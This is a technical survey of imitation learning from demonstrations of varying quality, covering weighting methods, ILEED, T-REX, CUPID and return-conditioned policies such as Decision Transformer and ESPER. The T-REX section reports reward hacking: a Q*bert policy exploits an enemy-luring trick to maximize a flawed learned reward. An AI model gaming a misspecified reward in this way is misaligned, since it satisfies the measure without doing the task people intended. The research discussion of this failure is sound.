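Researchers can control the quality of demonstrations more tightly by starting with an expert program and disturbing its actions. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, did this on four simulated tasks in which a robot hand operates a laptop, a faucet, a toilet and a bucket. At each step they added a disturbance η, which changed according to

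η(next) = η − 0.15 η Δt + σ √Δt ξ

where Δt is a tenth of a second, ξ is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. The middle term pulls the disturbance back toward zero, so the hand drifts off course for a while instead of trembling at random. They chose σ for each task so that the expert's success fell from nearly 100% to between 14% and 19%.

They then replaced a growing share of the clean demonstrations with noisy ones, keeping the total fixed. Every method they tested got worse as the noisy share rose, including methods that use rewards to favor better actions. This design isolates the quality of execution well because the same expert produced both kinds of demonstration, so the data can't contain conflicts between different people's methods.

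Adding noise to an expert's actions is a poor model of a mixed group of people. The noise averages out to zero around the expert's action, so with enough data a learner could recover much of what the expert intended. Human hesitation and detours don't cancel out, because they all slow the task down. The noisy demonstrations also mostly fail, whereas the operators in robomimic's "Worse" group were slow but finished the task.

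Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their noise leaves out hesitation, repeated grasps, indirect paths and pauses. These flaws seem to account for most of the problems in their own recordings. In 70 human demonstrations of inserting a tube, they marked 1,756 problematic steps, of which 56% were detours, 28% hesitation and only 17% jerky or abrupt movement.

Mixing sources doesn't always have a visible cost. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*

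A 2026 paper compared 40 human demonstrations per task with 20 human and 20 machine-generated ones, on four tasks such as stacking cups and folding a cloth. Policies trained on each set succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts. But with so few attempts, chance could hide a difference of about 15 percentage points. An excess like the 13% on Square would lower success by only about 5 points, so this comparison could miss it.

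## Can a learner work out which demonstrations to trust?

A learner can reduce the harm from weak demonstrations by giving them less weight, but to identify them it needs some information beyond the recorded actions. The actions alone show only which demonstrators agree, and when most demonstrators share an error, a learner that relies on agreement will trust the wrong ones. The table groups the main methods by the information they add.

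| Extra information | What the learner does with it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scores for some demonstrations | Predicts scores for the rest and weights them all | The scorers recognize good actions |
| A small trusted set | Gives more weight to actions that resemble the trusted ones | The trusted set covers the good ways to do the task |
| The identity of each demonstrator | Estimates everyone's skill together with the policy | Skilled people agree, and errors scatter |
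| A ranking of attempts | Learns a reward that explains the ranking | Whatever makes a fair attempt better than a poor one also makes an excellent one better than a fair one |
| Trial runs of a trained policy | Drops the demonstrations that led to failures | The trials measure success correctly |

### Quality scores for some demonstrations

Many people can judge a skill that they can't perform. A basketball fan, for instance, may recognize a bad pass without being able to throw a good one. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, used this idea to correct a mixed record. A scorer gives some of the situation–action pairs a confidence score r, the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy and not from a worse one. If p(x) is the frequency of pair x in the whole record, and α is the share of the record that the optimal policy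 produced, Bayes' rule gives the frequency of x under the optimal policy:

p(x | optimal) = r(x) p(x) / α

Weighting every pair by r/α therefore gives the mixed record the same distribution as the expert's. Suppose 60 of 100 people chose action A in the same situation and 40 chose B, and the scorer gives A a confidence of 0.1 and B a confidence of 0.9. Multiplying by r gives counts of 6 and 36, and dividing both by α doesn't change their ratio, so the copy chooses B 86% of the time instead of 40%.

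Scoring takes time, so one of Wu and colleagues' two methods trains a classifier on both scored and unscored pairs to predict the missing scores. The method then trains a policy by adversarial imitation. The policy attempts the task, a second network learns to distinguish its attempts from the weighted demonstrations, and the policy receives a reward when the network can't tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walking and swimming robots. One optimal program and two partly trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, and 20% of the pairs had scores. Both methods clearly beat ordinary adversarial imitation on the same data, and the second came close to the optimal program on four tasks. But the scores came from a classifier, not from people. Random errors in the scores did little harm, as expected, since they mostly cancel over thousands of pairs. The experiment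 did not test scorers who believe the same false rule as the demonstrators and would therefore give the wrong action a high score every time.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) describes a later method that needs no scorer. The learner adjusts the confidence scores during training so that the policy it gets from the weighted data does better on a separate measure of quality. The method still needs a source for that measure.

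### A small trusted set

Sometimes a team has a few demonstrations from someone it trusts and a large pool from everyone else. Copying only the trusted person would waste the pool, so the team can train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the trusted set, and give more weight to pairs in the pool that resemble the trusted ones.

If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of trusted and pooled data, its ideal output for a pair is D = t/(t + m), where t is the pair's frequency in the trusted set and m is its frequency in the pool. The ratio D/(1 − D) equals t/m, so weighting the pool by this ratio gives it the trusted set's frequencies. The copy can gain from this because a discriminator generalizes and can find good actions in situations that the trusted person never recorded but that resemble recorded ones.

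Xu and colleagues introduced a more elaborate version in 2022, discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC). It allows for the fact that the pool also contains good pairs, which a discriminator should not learn to reject. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) gives the quantity that DWBC's discriminator minimizes:

η E_T[−ln D] + E_M[−ln(1 − D)] − η E_T[−ln(1 − D)]

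E_T is an average over the trusted set and E_M is an average over the mixed pool. The first term raises D on trusted pairs, and the second lowers it on pooled pairs. The third offsets part of the second, where η is the share of good pairs in the pool. The discriminator also receives the probability the current policy assigns to the action, so the discriminator and policy train together.

*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that a discriminator with this extra input is no longer guaranteed to estimate the frequencies correctly. In tests with two kinds of pool, one with noisy expert data and one with everything a program had recorded while learning, DWBC did well on only one, while a method close to the simple ratio above did well on both.

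Newer work has found two more weaknesses. When the trusted set is tiny and the pool is huge, the discriminator tends to learn a biased boundary, which makes the weights unreliable. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds a penalty to the discriminator's training to counter this. The weights also measure resemblance to the trusted demonstrator rather than skill, so if the trusted driver always passes obstacles on the left, a skilled driver who passes on the right gets almost no weight. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) therefore proposes weighting a demonstrated action by how much better it is than what the current policy would do.

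Losing the second driver's demonstrations does not always hurt, since mixing two skilled operators' methods made robot policies worse on the nut-fitting task. The loss matters more when the second driver's method works in situations where the trusted one fails. A team that also has examples of what not to do can train a second discriminator on them and subtract its output from that of the first, which ranks unfamiliar actions above actions that resemble known mistakes. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) includes this extension of DWBC in its comparisons.

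### The identity of each demonstrator

A record often shows who acted even when it doesn't show how good they were. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, a method that needs only these names. It assumes that every demonstrator k follows the same ideal policy π* part of the time and otherwise picks at random among the N possible actions:

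πₖ(a | s) = ρₖ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρₖ(s)) / N

Here ρₖ(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in situation s, from 0 for random behavior to 1 for ideal behavior. ILEED calculates it by learning which skills each situation requires and how much of each skill each demonstrator has. For continuous actions, such as robot movements, lower expertise means a wider spread around the ideal action. Training adjusts the ideal policy and the expertise levels together to maximize the total log-probability of the recorded actions. If everyone's expertise is fixed at 1, this is ordinary behavior cloning.

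On the nut-fitting task with robomimic's six operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary policy with memory. It gained 7 to 8 percentage points on data from a single skill group, 3 to 4 points on pairs of groups, and nothing on all six operators together. If ILEED worked by identifying the weaker operators, it should have helped most when strong and weak ones were mixed. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so the pattern could be due to chance. It could also mean that modeling the spread of actions helps for some reason other than identifying who is skilled.

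Chess provides clearer evidence about the expertise estimates themselves. Beliaev and colleagues took king-and-pawn endgames from Lichess, sorted the players into five groups by rating, and hid the ratings from ILEED. Its estimates ranked the groups correctly, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, although the top two differed by only 0.0001.

Both the ordering and the gains depend on skilled people agreeing more than unskilled ones do. Suppose instead that a chess position has ten legal moves and ten players have faced it many times. Eight learned a false rule and play the wrong move, A, 91% of the time, while the other two play the right move, B, 91% of the time. Each player spreads the remaining 9% evenly over the other nine moves.

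ILEED fits this record best by taking A as the ideal move and giving the eight an expertise of 0.9 and the two an expertise of 0. The average log-probability of a recorded move is then −0.86, compared with −1.94 if B is the ideal move and −0.91 for ordinary cloning. A clone that samples its moves would still play the right move 19% of the time, but ILEED's policy would never play it.

A good record in other positions helps the two experts less than one might expect. If other positions have already settled everyone's expertise, one move by a player with expertise ρ counts as evidence for that move with a weight of

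ln(1 + Nρ / (1 − ρ))

A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 gets a weight of 4.5, and one with an expertise of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.25. The eight less skilled demonstrators would therefore outweigh the two more skilled ones, by 10.0 to 9.0, even if the eight found the ideal move only 28% of the time elsewhere and the two found it 91% of the time.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replaced the assumption that errors are random. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats each demonstrator as a mixture of one good policy and one bad policy, which everyone shares in different proportions. Bad behavior can then be perfectly consistent. The method starts by guessing each person's proportion of good actions and then repeats two steps:

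1. It trains a network to score every situation–action pair, so that the scores and the current proportions together predict which demonstrator produced the pair. Pairs that come mostly from people with high proportions get high scores.
2. It sets each person's proportion to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.

This sorts the actions into two kinds but doesn't show which kind is good, because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout would fit the data equally well. An expert therefore checks a few pairs, and if most are the wrong way round, the method reverses all its scores. The main experiments used five checks, but one worked about as well. Finally, the method trains the policy in a simulator with the scores as its reward, and the policy's attempts help refine the scores.

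In the hardest test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, LEOS-IL earned an average return of 5,932 and ILEED 1,377. The comparison is uneven because ILEED doesn't practice in the simulator, but the other methods that did practice reached at most 1,440. The test also favored LEOS-IL because each demonstrator was an artificial mixture of one good and one bad program, as the method assumes, and because the experimenters set the share of pairs treated as good to the true share, which a team with real data would not know. Still, the result shows that a learner can recover a good policy when most of the demonstrated actions are bad, with a little help from someone who recognizes that policy.

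### Rankings

It is often easier to say which of two attempts went better than to score either one. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, uses such comparisons to learn a reward. A network assigns a number to every situation, and adding up the numbers gives a total for each attempt. If attempts i and j have totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the model's probability that j is the better one is

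exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

A lead of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the given ranking as probable as possible, using many short clips from the attempts. A policy then learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as possible. It can exceed the best demonstration because it isn't copying any of them. If a robot moved faster in the higher-ranked attempts, the network may learn to reward speed, and the policy can go faster than any demonstrator did.

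Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari video games. For each game, they used 12 attempts by partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table shows results for five of them, with a clone for comparison.

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
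| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

These figures are the best of three training runs. In Hero, the learned reward was useless outside the range of the demonstrations, and the policy scored nothing. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. In Q*bert, the policy got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward for that game predicted true scores poorly, so the success was partly luck. A policy that maximizes a slightly wrong reward can just as easily find a trick that scores nothing.

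Results with human data were weaker but still positive. When T-REX learned from novice players' attempts, ranked by true score, it beat the best player in three of five games. In another test, paid online workers watched pairs of videos of the programs' attempts and judged which was better. They were right about only 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX outperformed the demonstrations in five of eight games.

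D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) needs no human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained a clone of the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions as it attempted the task, and ranked the attempts with less noise higher. They then used T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking. Policies trained on that reward could significantly outperform the demonstrator on simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

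The paper also proves when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrations. It is sufficient that

best possible return − demonstrations' return > ε + 2δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation and γ is the factor by which each further step into the future counts for less. The remaining term, ε, measures how far the new policy's behavior is from that of the best possible policy. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is off by up to 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrations must fall short of the best possible return by more than 2 points. Improvement is thus easier to guarantee when the demonstrators are far from perfect.

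D-REX depends on added noise making behavior worse, which is a reasonable assumption if demonstrators are clumsy but wrong if they consistently make the same mistake. Suppose a policy cloned from the demonstrations makes their shared error 90% of the time in a situation with ten possible actions. Replacing half its actions with random ones lowers the rate to 50%. The error is therefore most common in the attempts with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest, so the network learns to reward it.

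*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* reports that rankings also helped in experiments on existing records from a computer tutoring system and from hospitals. Adding weaker demonstrations without ranking them made the learned policies worse, while adding them with a ranking gave consistent gains, even when the policy had to carry over from one semester's students to the next. A further method improved on this by spreading each demonstration's rank over its individual decisions, since a patient with a bad outcome may still have received mostly good treatment. The dissertation also includes a classroom trial, but it tested a different policy.

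### Trial runs of the trained policy

A demonstration can be successful and still be a bad one to copy. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that copies this may drop it. Nothing in the recording reveals the problem, whereas a few attempts by the robot do. Demo-SCORE, which Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) describe in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, uses such attempts in four steps:

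1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let versions of the policy from several points in training attempt the task, and note which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict, from any situation in an attempt, whether that attempt succeeded. Choose among candidate classifiers by testing them on attempts by another version of the policy.
4. Apply the classifier to the demonstrations, drop those whose average predicted success is below the average for the trial attempts, and retrain.

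On a simulated nut-fitting task that combined a skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones, this raised success from 79.9% to 94.4%. Ten attempts per version were enough to reach 92.0%. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average, with 30 attempts per policy. The researchers had deliberately recorded a variety of grasps for those tasks. A fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, used 124 demonstrations from a crowd of volunteers and 100 from experts. The robot completed the whole task in none of its attempts before filtering and in 20% afterward.

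Demo-SCORE looks for situations that are typical of failure, which may not be the situations that caused it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's success. They use an influence function, a calculation that predicts how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. For a recorded pair (s, a) and an action a′ that the policy took in situation s′ during a trial, the influence is

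−∇ln π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The first factor is the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to make a′ more likely. The last is the direction in which training on the recorded pair moves them, and H corrects for the curvature of the training objective. The result is positive if training more on the pair would make a′ more likely. CUPID adds up these influences over each trial, reverses the sign of the sum if the trial failed, and averages over trials. Demonstrations that promote the actions in failed trials rank lowest.

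Agia and colleagues compared the two methods on robomimic's human demonstrations. Demo-SCORE was relatively ineffective because successful and failed attempts passed through similar situations. A third method, DemInf, which rates demonstrations without any trials, kept more of the demonstrations robomimic labels high quality, but CUPID's selections produced policies that were as good or better. How much selection helped depended on the task. On a task with two robot arms, the best policy used fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On nut-fitting, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, which agrees with the finding that weak demonstrations on that task are worth keeping.

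In one of their experiments, which resembles the chess position with the false rule, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third lifted it into place. For the test, the researchers secretly changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. DemInf did not help, because it rated the lifting demonstrations, which varied more, as lower in quality. Demo-SCORE could not run because it had no successful attempt to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after it removed enough of them, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

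The sliding demonstrators had not made a mistake, since their method worked on the bin they had. But the experiment shows why a learner can correct the majority by using outcomes but not by measuring agreement among demonstrators. To use outcomes, somebody has to define success and let the robot fail, 25 times in this case, under the conditions in which it will operate.

### Separating goals from errors

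Each of these methods adds an assumption about what counts as better. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a learner needs some such assumption to infer what a person is trying to do. The paper describes a person as a reward R, what the person wants, and a planner p, everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's policy is p(R). An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

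Any reward fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough. Suppose a chess player leaves the queen to be captured. The player's whole record is compatible with at least four accounts:

- The player wants to win and sometimes overlooks captures.
- The player wants nothing and makes these moves regardless.
- The player wants to make exactly these moves and does so perfectly.
- The player wants to lose and is as bad at losing as the first player is at winning.

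Watching more games would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every position. A wrong guess can also have serious consequences. For any policy an AI follows on the person's behalf, at least one reward compatible with the person's behavior would make the policy's shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the second and third accounts are almost as simple as any account can be. A program for any planner and reward already determines the player's moves, and adding that the player wants nothing, or wants exactly those moves, takes only a few more lines. The fourth account is about as simple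 as the first, since it only puts a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward. The first, sensible account probably needs a longer program than the second and third, because it has to specify which captures the player overlooks and why. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and the whole result depends on using a programming language in which such additions are short.

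The ambiguity affects any attempt to remove the errors, but not plain behavior cloning, which copies the moves, errors included, without inferring their purpose. A small version of the ambiguity appeared in LEOS-IL when its scores came out reversed.

A little extra information can remove much of the ambiguity. One expert check was enough to set the direction of LEOS-IL's scores correctly. Brown, Goo and Niekum calculated that if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison between two attempts halves the remaining range of possible weights on average, so about seven comparisons rule out 99% of it. Real comparisons are neither random nor always right, so more are needed.

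Assumptions about errors can also help a learner work out which demonstrations to trust. Suppose a player faces two moves and chooses A 60% of the time. In ILEED's model, the player may have an expertise of 1 and an ideal policy that plays A 60% of the time, or an expertise of 0.2 and an ideal policy that always plays A. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the learner can use data from other situations to tell which is true if the situations draw on the same skills, the learner already knows which skills each one requires, and errors are random.

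Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair." People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that could also be given to a machine. With enough data, a few such assumptions might determine the rest. A definition of success is enough for tasks like fitting a nut or tucking away a bin. The problem is harder for an AI meant to learn an overseer's goals, because people's judgments of what is a mistake are less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational choice between two gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

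## Does asking a model for a high score produce high-scoring behavior?

Asking a model for a high score works when its actions almost entirely determine the score and the demonstrations include scores that high. When luck also matters, the model copies people who took bad risks and happened to win. It also usually can't combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another, although some newer methods partly can.

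This approach trains the model on every attempt, labeled with its result, so no one has to decide which demonstrators to trust. A lost chess game becomes a correct example of how to lose, and a user who wants good chess asks the model for a win.

### Training on the result

A return-conditioned policy takes in a situation and a desired return and puts out a probability for each action. Engineers build and use one in three steps:

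1. Label every recorded action with the return that followed it, meaning the reward collected from that moment to the end of the attempt.
2. Train a network to predict the action from the situation and this return, with the same objective as behavior cloning.
3. Request a high return when the policy acts, and subtract each reward from the request as the policy earns it.

If a user requests 100 points in a video game and the policy scores 30 in the first minute, the request drops to 70. In chess the reward comes only at the end, so a request for a win, encoded as 1, stays at 1 for the whole game. The method resembles giving a chess model a player's rating, except that the label describes the result of the attempt rather than the player.

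The idea goes back to *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Many reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards, predict the return from the action. Schmidhuber reversed this and predicted the action from the return. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working algorithm that accepts commands such as "earn R points in the next h steps." In a small problem, simple counting gives the answer:

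probability of action a = N(a, s, R, h) / N(s, R, h)

Here N(s, R, h) is the number of recorded stretches that start in situation s, last h steps and earn R points, and N(a, s, R, h) is the number of those that begin with action a. In the toy example, one action earns 2 points and then leads to a loss of 1, while another earns 1 point immediately. A command for 1 point in one step selects the second action, and a command for 1 point in two steps selects the first. In larger problems, most combinations of these variables never occur in the record, so a network has to generalize from similar ones.

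Srivastava and colleagues let their agents practice between rounds of training. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used only a fixed record, as in behavior cloning. Its policy is a transformer, the network design behind language models, which takes in the situations, actions and remaining requests from the last several steps. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) named this family of methods "RL via supervised learning" and found that an ordinary two-layer network often did about as well as the transformer.

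### What a request changes

Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy does. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it as

π(a | s, R) = π(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The first factor is the probability that the demonstrators took action a, as in the mixture policy. P(R | s, a) is the share of attempts that earned R after action a in state s, and P(R | s) is the share that earned R after any action in that state. Requesting a score therefore reweights the probabilities of the demonstrators' actions, so an action that nobody took has probability zero whatever score is requested.

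Suppose 100 players reach the same chess position. Sixty play move A and win 40% of their games, 30 play B and win 60%, and 10 play C and win 50%. The moves account for 24, 18 and 5 wins. A policy asked to win therefore plays A 51% of the time, B 38% and C 11%. Asking for a win raises B's share only from 30% to 38%, and a greedy policy would still play A.

If all 60 games with A had ended in defeat, asking for a win would rule out A completely, whereas a majority vote would still choose it. But asking for a win corrects a mistake only to the extent that the mistake affects the result. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here, one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and only one demonstrator in ten chooses the better action. Each action then accounts for 9 successes per 100 attempts, so a policy asked for success picks each half the time. It succeeds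 in 50% of attempts, compared with 18% for a plain clone and 90% for always choosing the better action.

The results also depend on what the demonstrators did next. A sound chess sacrifice has a poor record if most players follow it up badly, so asking for a win makes the policy less likely to play it.

### Conditioning compared with cloning the best attempts

Filtered cloning can use the same returns more simply, to decide which attempts to keep. Chen and colleagues compared the two on eight sets of data from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 100 matches an expert program. The Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and a clone of the top 10% averaged 56.7, while a clone of everything averaged 39.5. (The Decision Transformer's eight separate scores actually average 54.9, which hardly affects the comparison.)

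The two methods also performed about equally well in a test where a program had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The data consisted of 10,000 attempts with random actions, of which about 3% succeeded. The Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, a clone of the successful attempts 95.1%, and a clone of all the attempts 1.6%. Both methods learned the task reliably from demonstrators with no skill because the data included successful attempts they could imitate.

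Filtering did much worse on Atari games, where Chen and colleagues used only 1% of a large record of play. In this table, a professional player scores 100 and random play scores 0.

| Game | Clone of top 10% | Clone of everything | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Q*bert | 6.6 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

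A filter that keeps a tenth of a small dataset leaves too little to learn from. Return conditioning keeps the weak attempts, and the network can still learn how to play from them. But memory contributed at least as much as requesting a high score. The clone trained on all the data had the same memory as the Decision Transformer, and when Chen and colleagues limited the Decision Transformer to the current step, its score fell to 73.9 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong, well below the clone's. The Breakout results also varied widely among the three training runs.

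Emmons and colleagues tested more kinds of data. In one task, a simulated robot arm learns from human demonstrations to do several kitchen jobs, such as opening a microwave. In others, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze.

| Method | Walking robots | Mazes | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of everything | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Clone of the best attempts | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | not tested |
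| RvS, asked for a high return | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| RvS, given a goal | not tested | 53.5 | 54.0 |

When Emmons and colleagues asked a policy for a high return on the kitchen task, it failed almost completely, although a plain clone of the same human demonstrations did well. They requested 110, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score, so the unfamiliar input may be part of the cause. Describing the goal, for example by giving the policy the target's location in the maze, worked much better. The researchers suggest that information about locations helps the network generalize in a way that a single number doesn't.

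Return conditioning also did little for walking robots when all the data came from random behavior. RvS, which conditions on return, averaged 3.8, compared with 2.9 for plain behavioral cloning. A small gain is expected, because return conditioning can only reweight recorded actions. A method that estimates the value of each action averaged 10.1.

### Lucky results

A return-conditioned policy can't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game that offers two gambles and a safe action that always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The demonstrators choose their actions at random.

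Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third won that gamble. A policy asked for 1 copies these proportions, so its expected return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The policy could have earned 1 every time. More data would not help, because it already matches the record perfectly. Attempts where the same gamble lost have a different label, so they don't affect what the policy does when asked for 1.

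Greedy choice would solve this particular problem, since the safe action is more common among the winners. It would fail if 70% of the demonstrators had taken the gamble and 30% the safe action. Per 100 attempts, the gamble would then produce 35 results of 1 and the safe action 30, so a greedy policy would gamble every time and average −2.5.

Asking for a higher score can make the problem worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action earns 100 1% of the time and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 10. Only the first action ever earns 100, so a policy asked for 100 always takes it and averages 1.

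Chess has the same problem, because the opponent's mistakes are luck from the player's point of view. A trap that loses to the correct reply may still win often against beginners. A model trained on beginners' games and asked to win would set the same trap against a master.

Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a policy reliably achieves a requested result if and only if knowing the result would not help anyone predict how the environment responds to the actions taken. "The player gambled" meets this condition because it doesn't reveal whether the player won. "The player earned 1" doesn't meet it because, if the player gambled, it reveals that they won.

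### Conditioning on what an attempt was worth on average

Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces each attempt's actual return with the average return of similar behavior. It has three phases:

1. One network sorts the attempts into clusters by how the demonstrator behaved. A second network tries to predict what the environment does next, and the first is penalized if knowing the cluster helps the second.
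2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, each action ideally gets its own cluster. Every attempt that took the safe action then gets the label 1, and every attempt that gambled gets −2.5, whether it won or lost. Asking the model for 1 now produces only the safe action.

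Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling game and two others. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the data came from a program that always played there, which presumably won some games by luck. In the sliding puzzle 2048, a player earned 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table also includes CQL (conservative Q-learning), which estimates the value of each action, using cautious estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The highest possible average in every game is 1.

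| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| CQL | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The size of ESPER's lead in Connect Four is unclear. The paper's table lists 0.80 for the Decision Transformer, but the text puts the policy's limit at 0.2, a win rate of about 60%. On 2048, using all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve the Decision Transformer, but it did bring ESPER closer to the requested return. ESPER depends on predicting the environment's behavior well, and its training can be unstable because its two networks are trained against each other.

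Yang and colleagues point out another weakness. Two very different behaviors can have the same average return, and a policy that conditions on this number will mix them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on a learned description of the behavior itself, written z. During training, they require that

I(r; z | history, s, a) = 0 and I(s′; z | history, s, a) = 0

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next situation and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Given everything up to and including the current action, z must therefore reveal nothing about how the dice will fall. When the policy acts, the method generates many possible descriptions, estimates the average return of each and uses the best. Yang and colleagues proved that with perfect training, the policy's true average return equals the estimate.

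The first test used the two-action problem, in which the better action succeeds often but few demonstrators choose it. Return conditioning and filtered cloning both chose each action half the time, as Bayes' rule predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. In a second test, a program crossed a slippery grid where it often moved sideways by accident. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than a plain clone, but Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

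### How much luck and how many good attempts

Luck matters less when it is rare and good results are common. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a policy can fall short of the requested return, given unlimited data and a perfect fit:

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. At any step, the outcome differs from the usual one with probability at most ε. At least a fraction α of the attempts from each starting situation earned the requested return. The policy must also subtract rewards from the requested return as it earns them.

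If nothing is random, ε is 0, and the policy achieves whatever return the user requests, provided some attempts earned it. Even a little randomness can make this guarantee useless. Suppose a task has 10 steps, one step in a thousand goes differently than usual, and a tenth of the attempts earned the requested return. The shortfall is then at most 0.001 × 12 × 100, or 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one attempt in a hundred earned that return, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. The limit is a worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed problems in which the shortfall comes close to it.

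A finite dataset may not contain a high return even if the demonstrators could have achieved it. If a task has 20 steps and the demonstrators choose correctly half the time at each one, a perfect attempt occurs about once in a million tries. A method based on dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the situations that follow it, only needs each correct step to appear somewhere in the data.

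Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two reward schemes using a simulated point moving around a plane. Under the first, the point earned 1 per step in a central goal area and lost 1 per step in a ring around it. The data came from random walks that drifted toward a corner. Few, if any, of these earned a positive return, and neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer ever learned to earn one. Under the second, the reward increased gradually toward the goal, and both methods did well because even imperfect attempts showed which direction was better.

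Return conditioning did better than cloning on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. The demonstrations were good but not perfect, and the reward distinguished the better ones. Return conditioning collapsed on the kitchen task, where people also supplied the data, so human data doesn't predict whether asking for a high score will help.

### Two mediocre attempts

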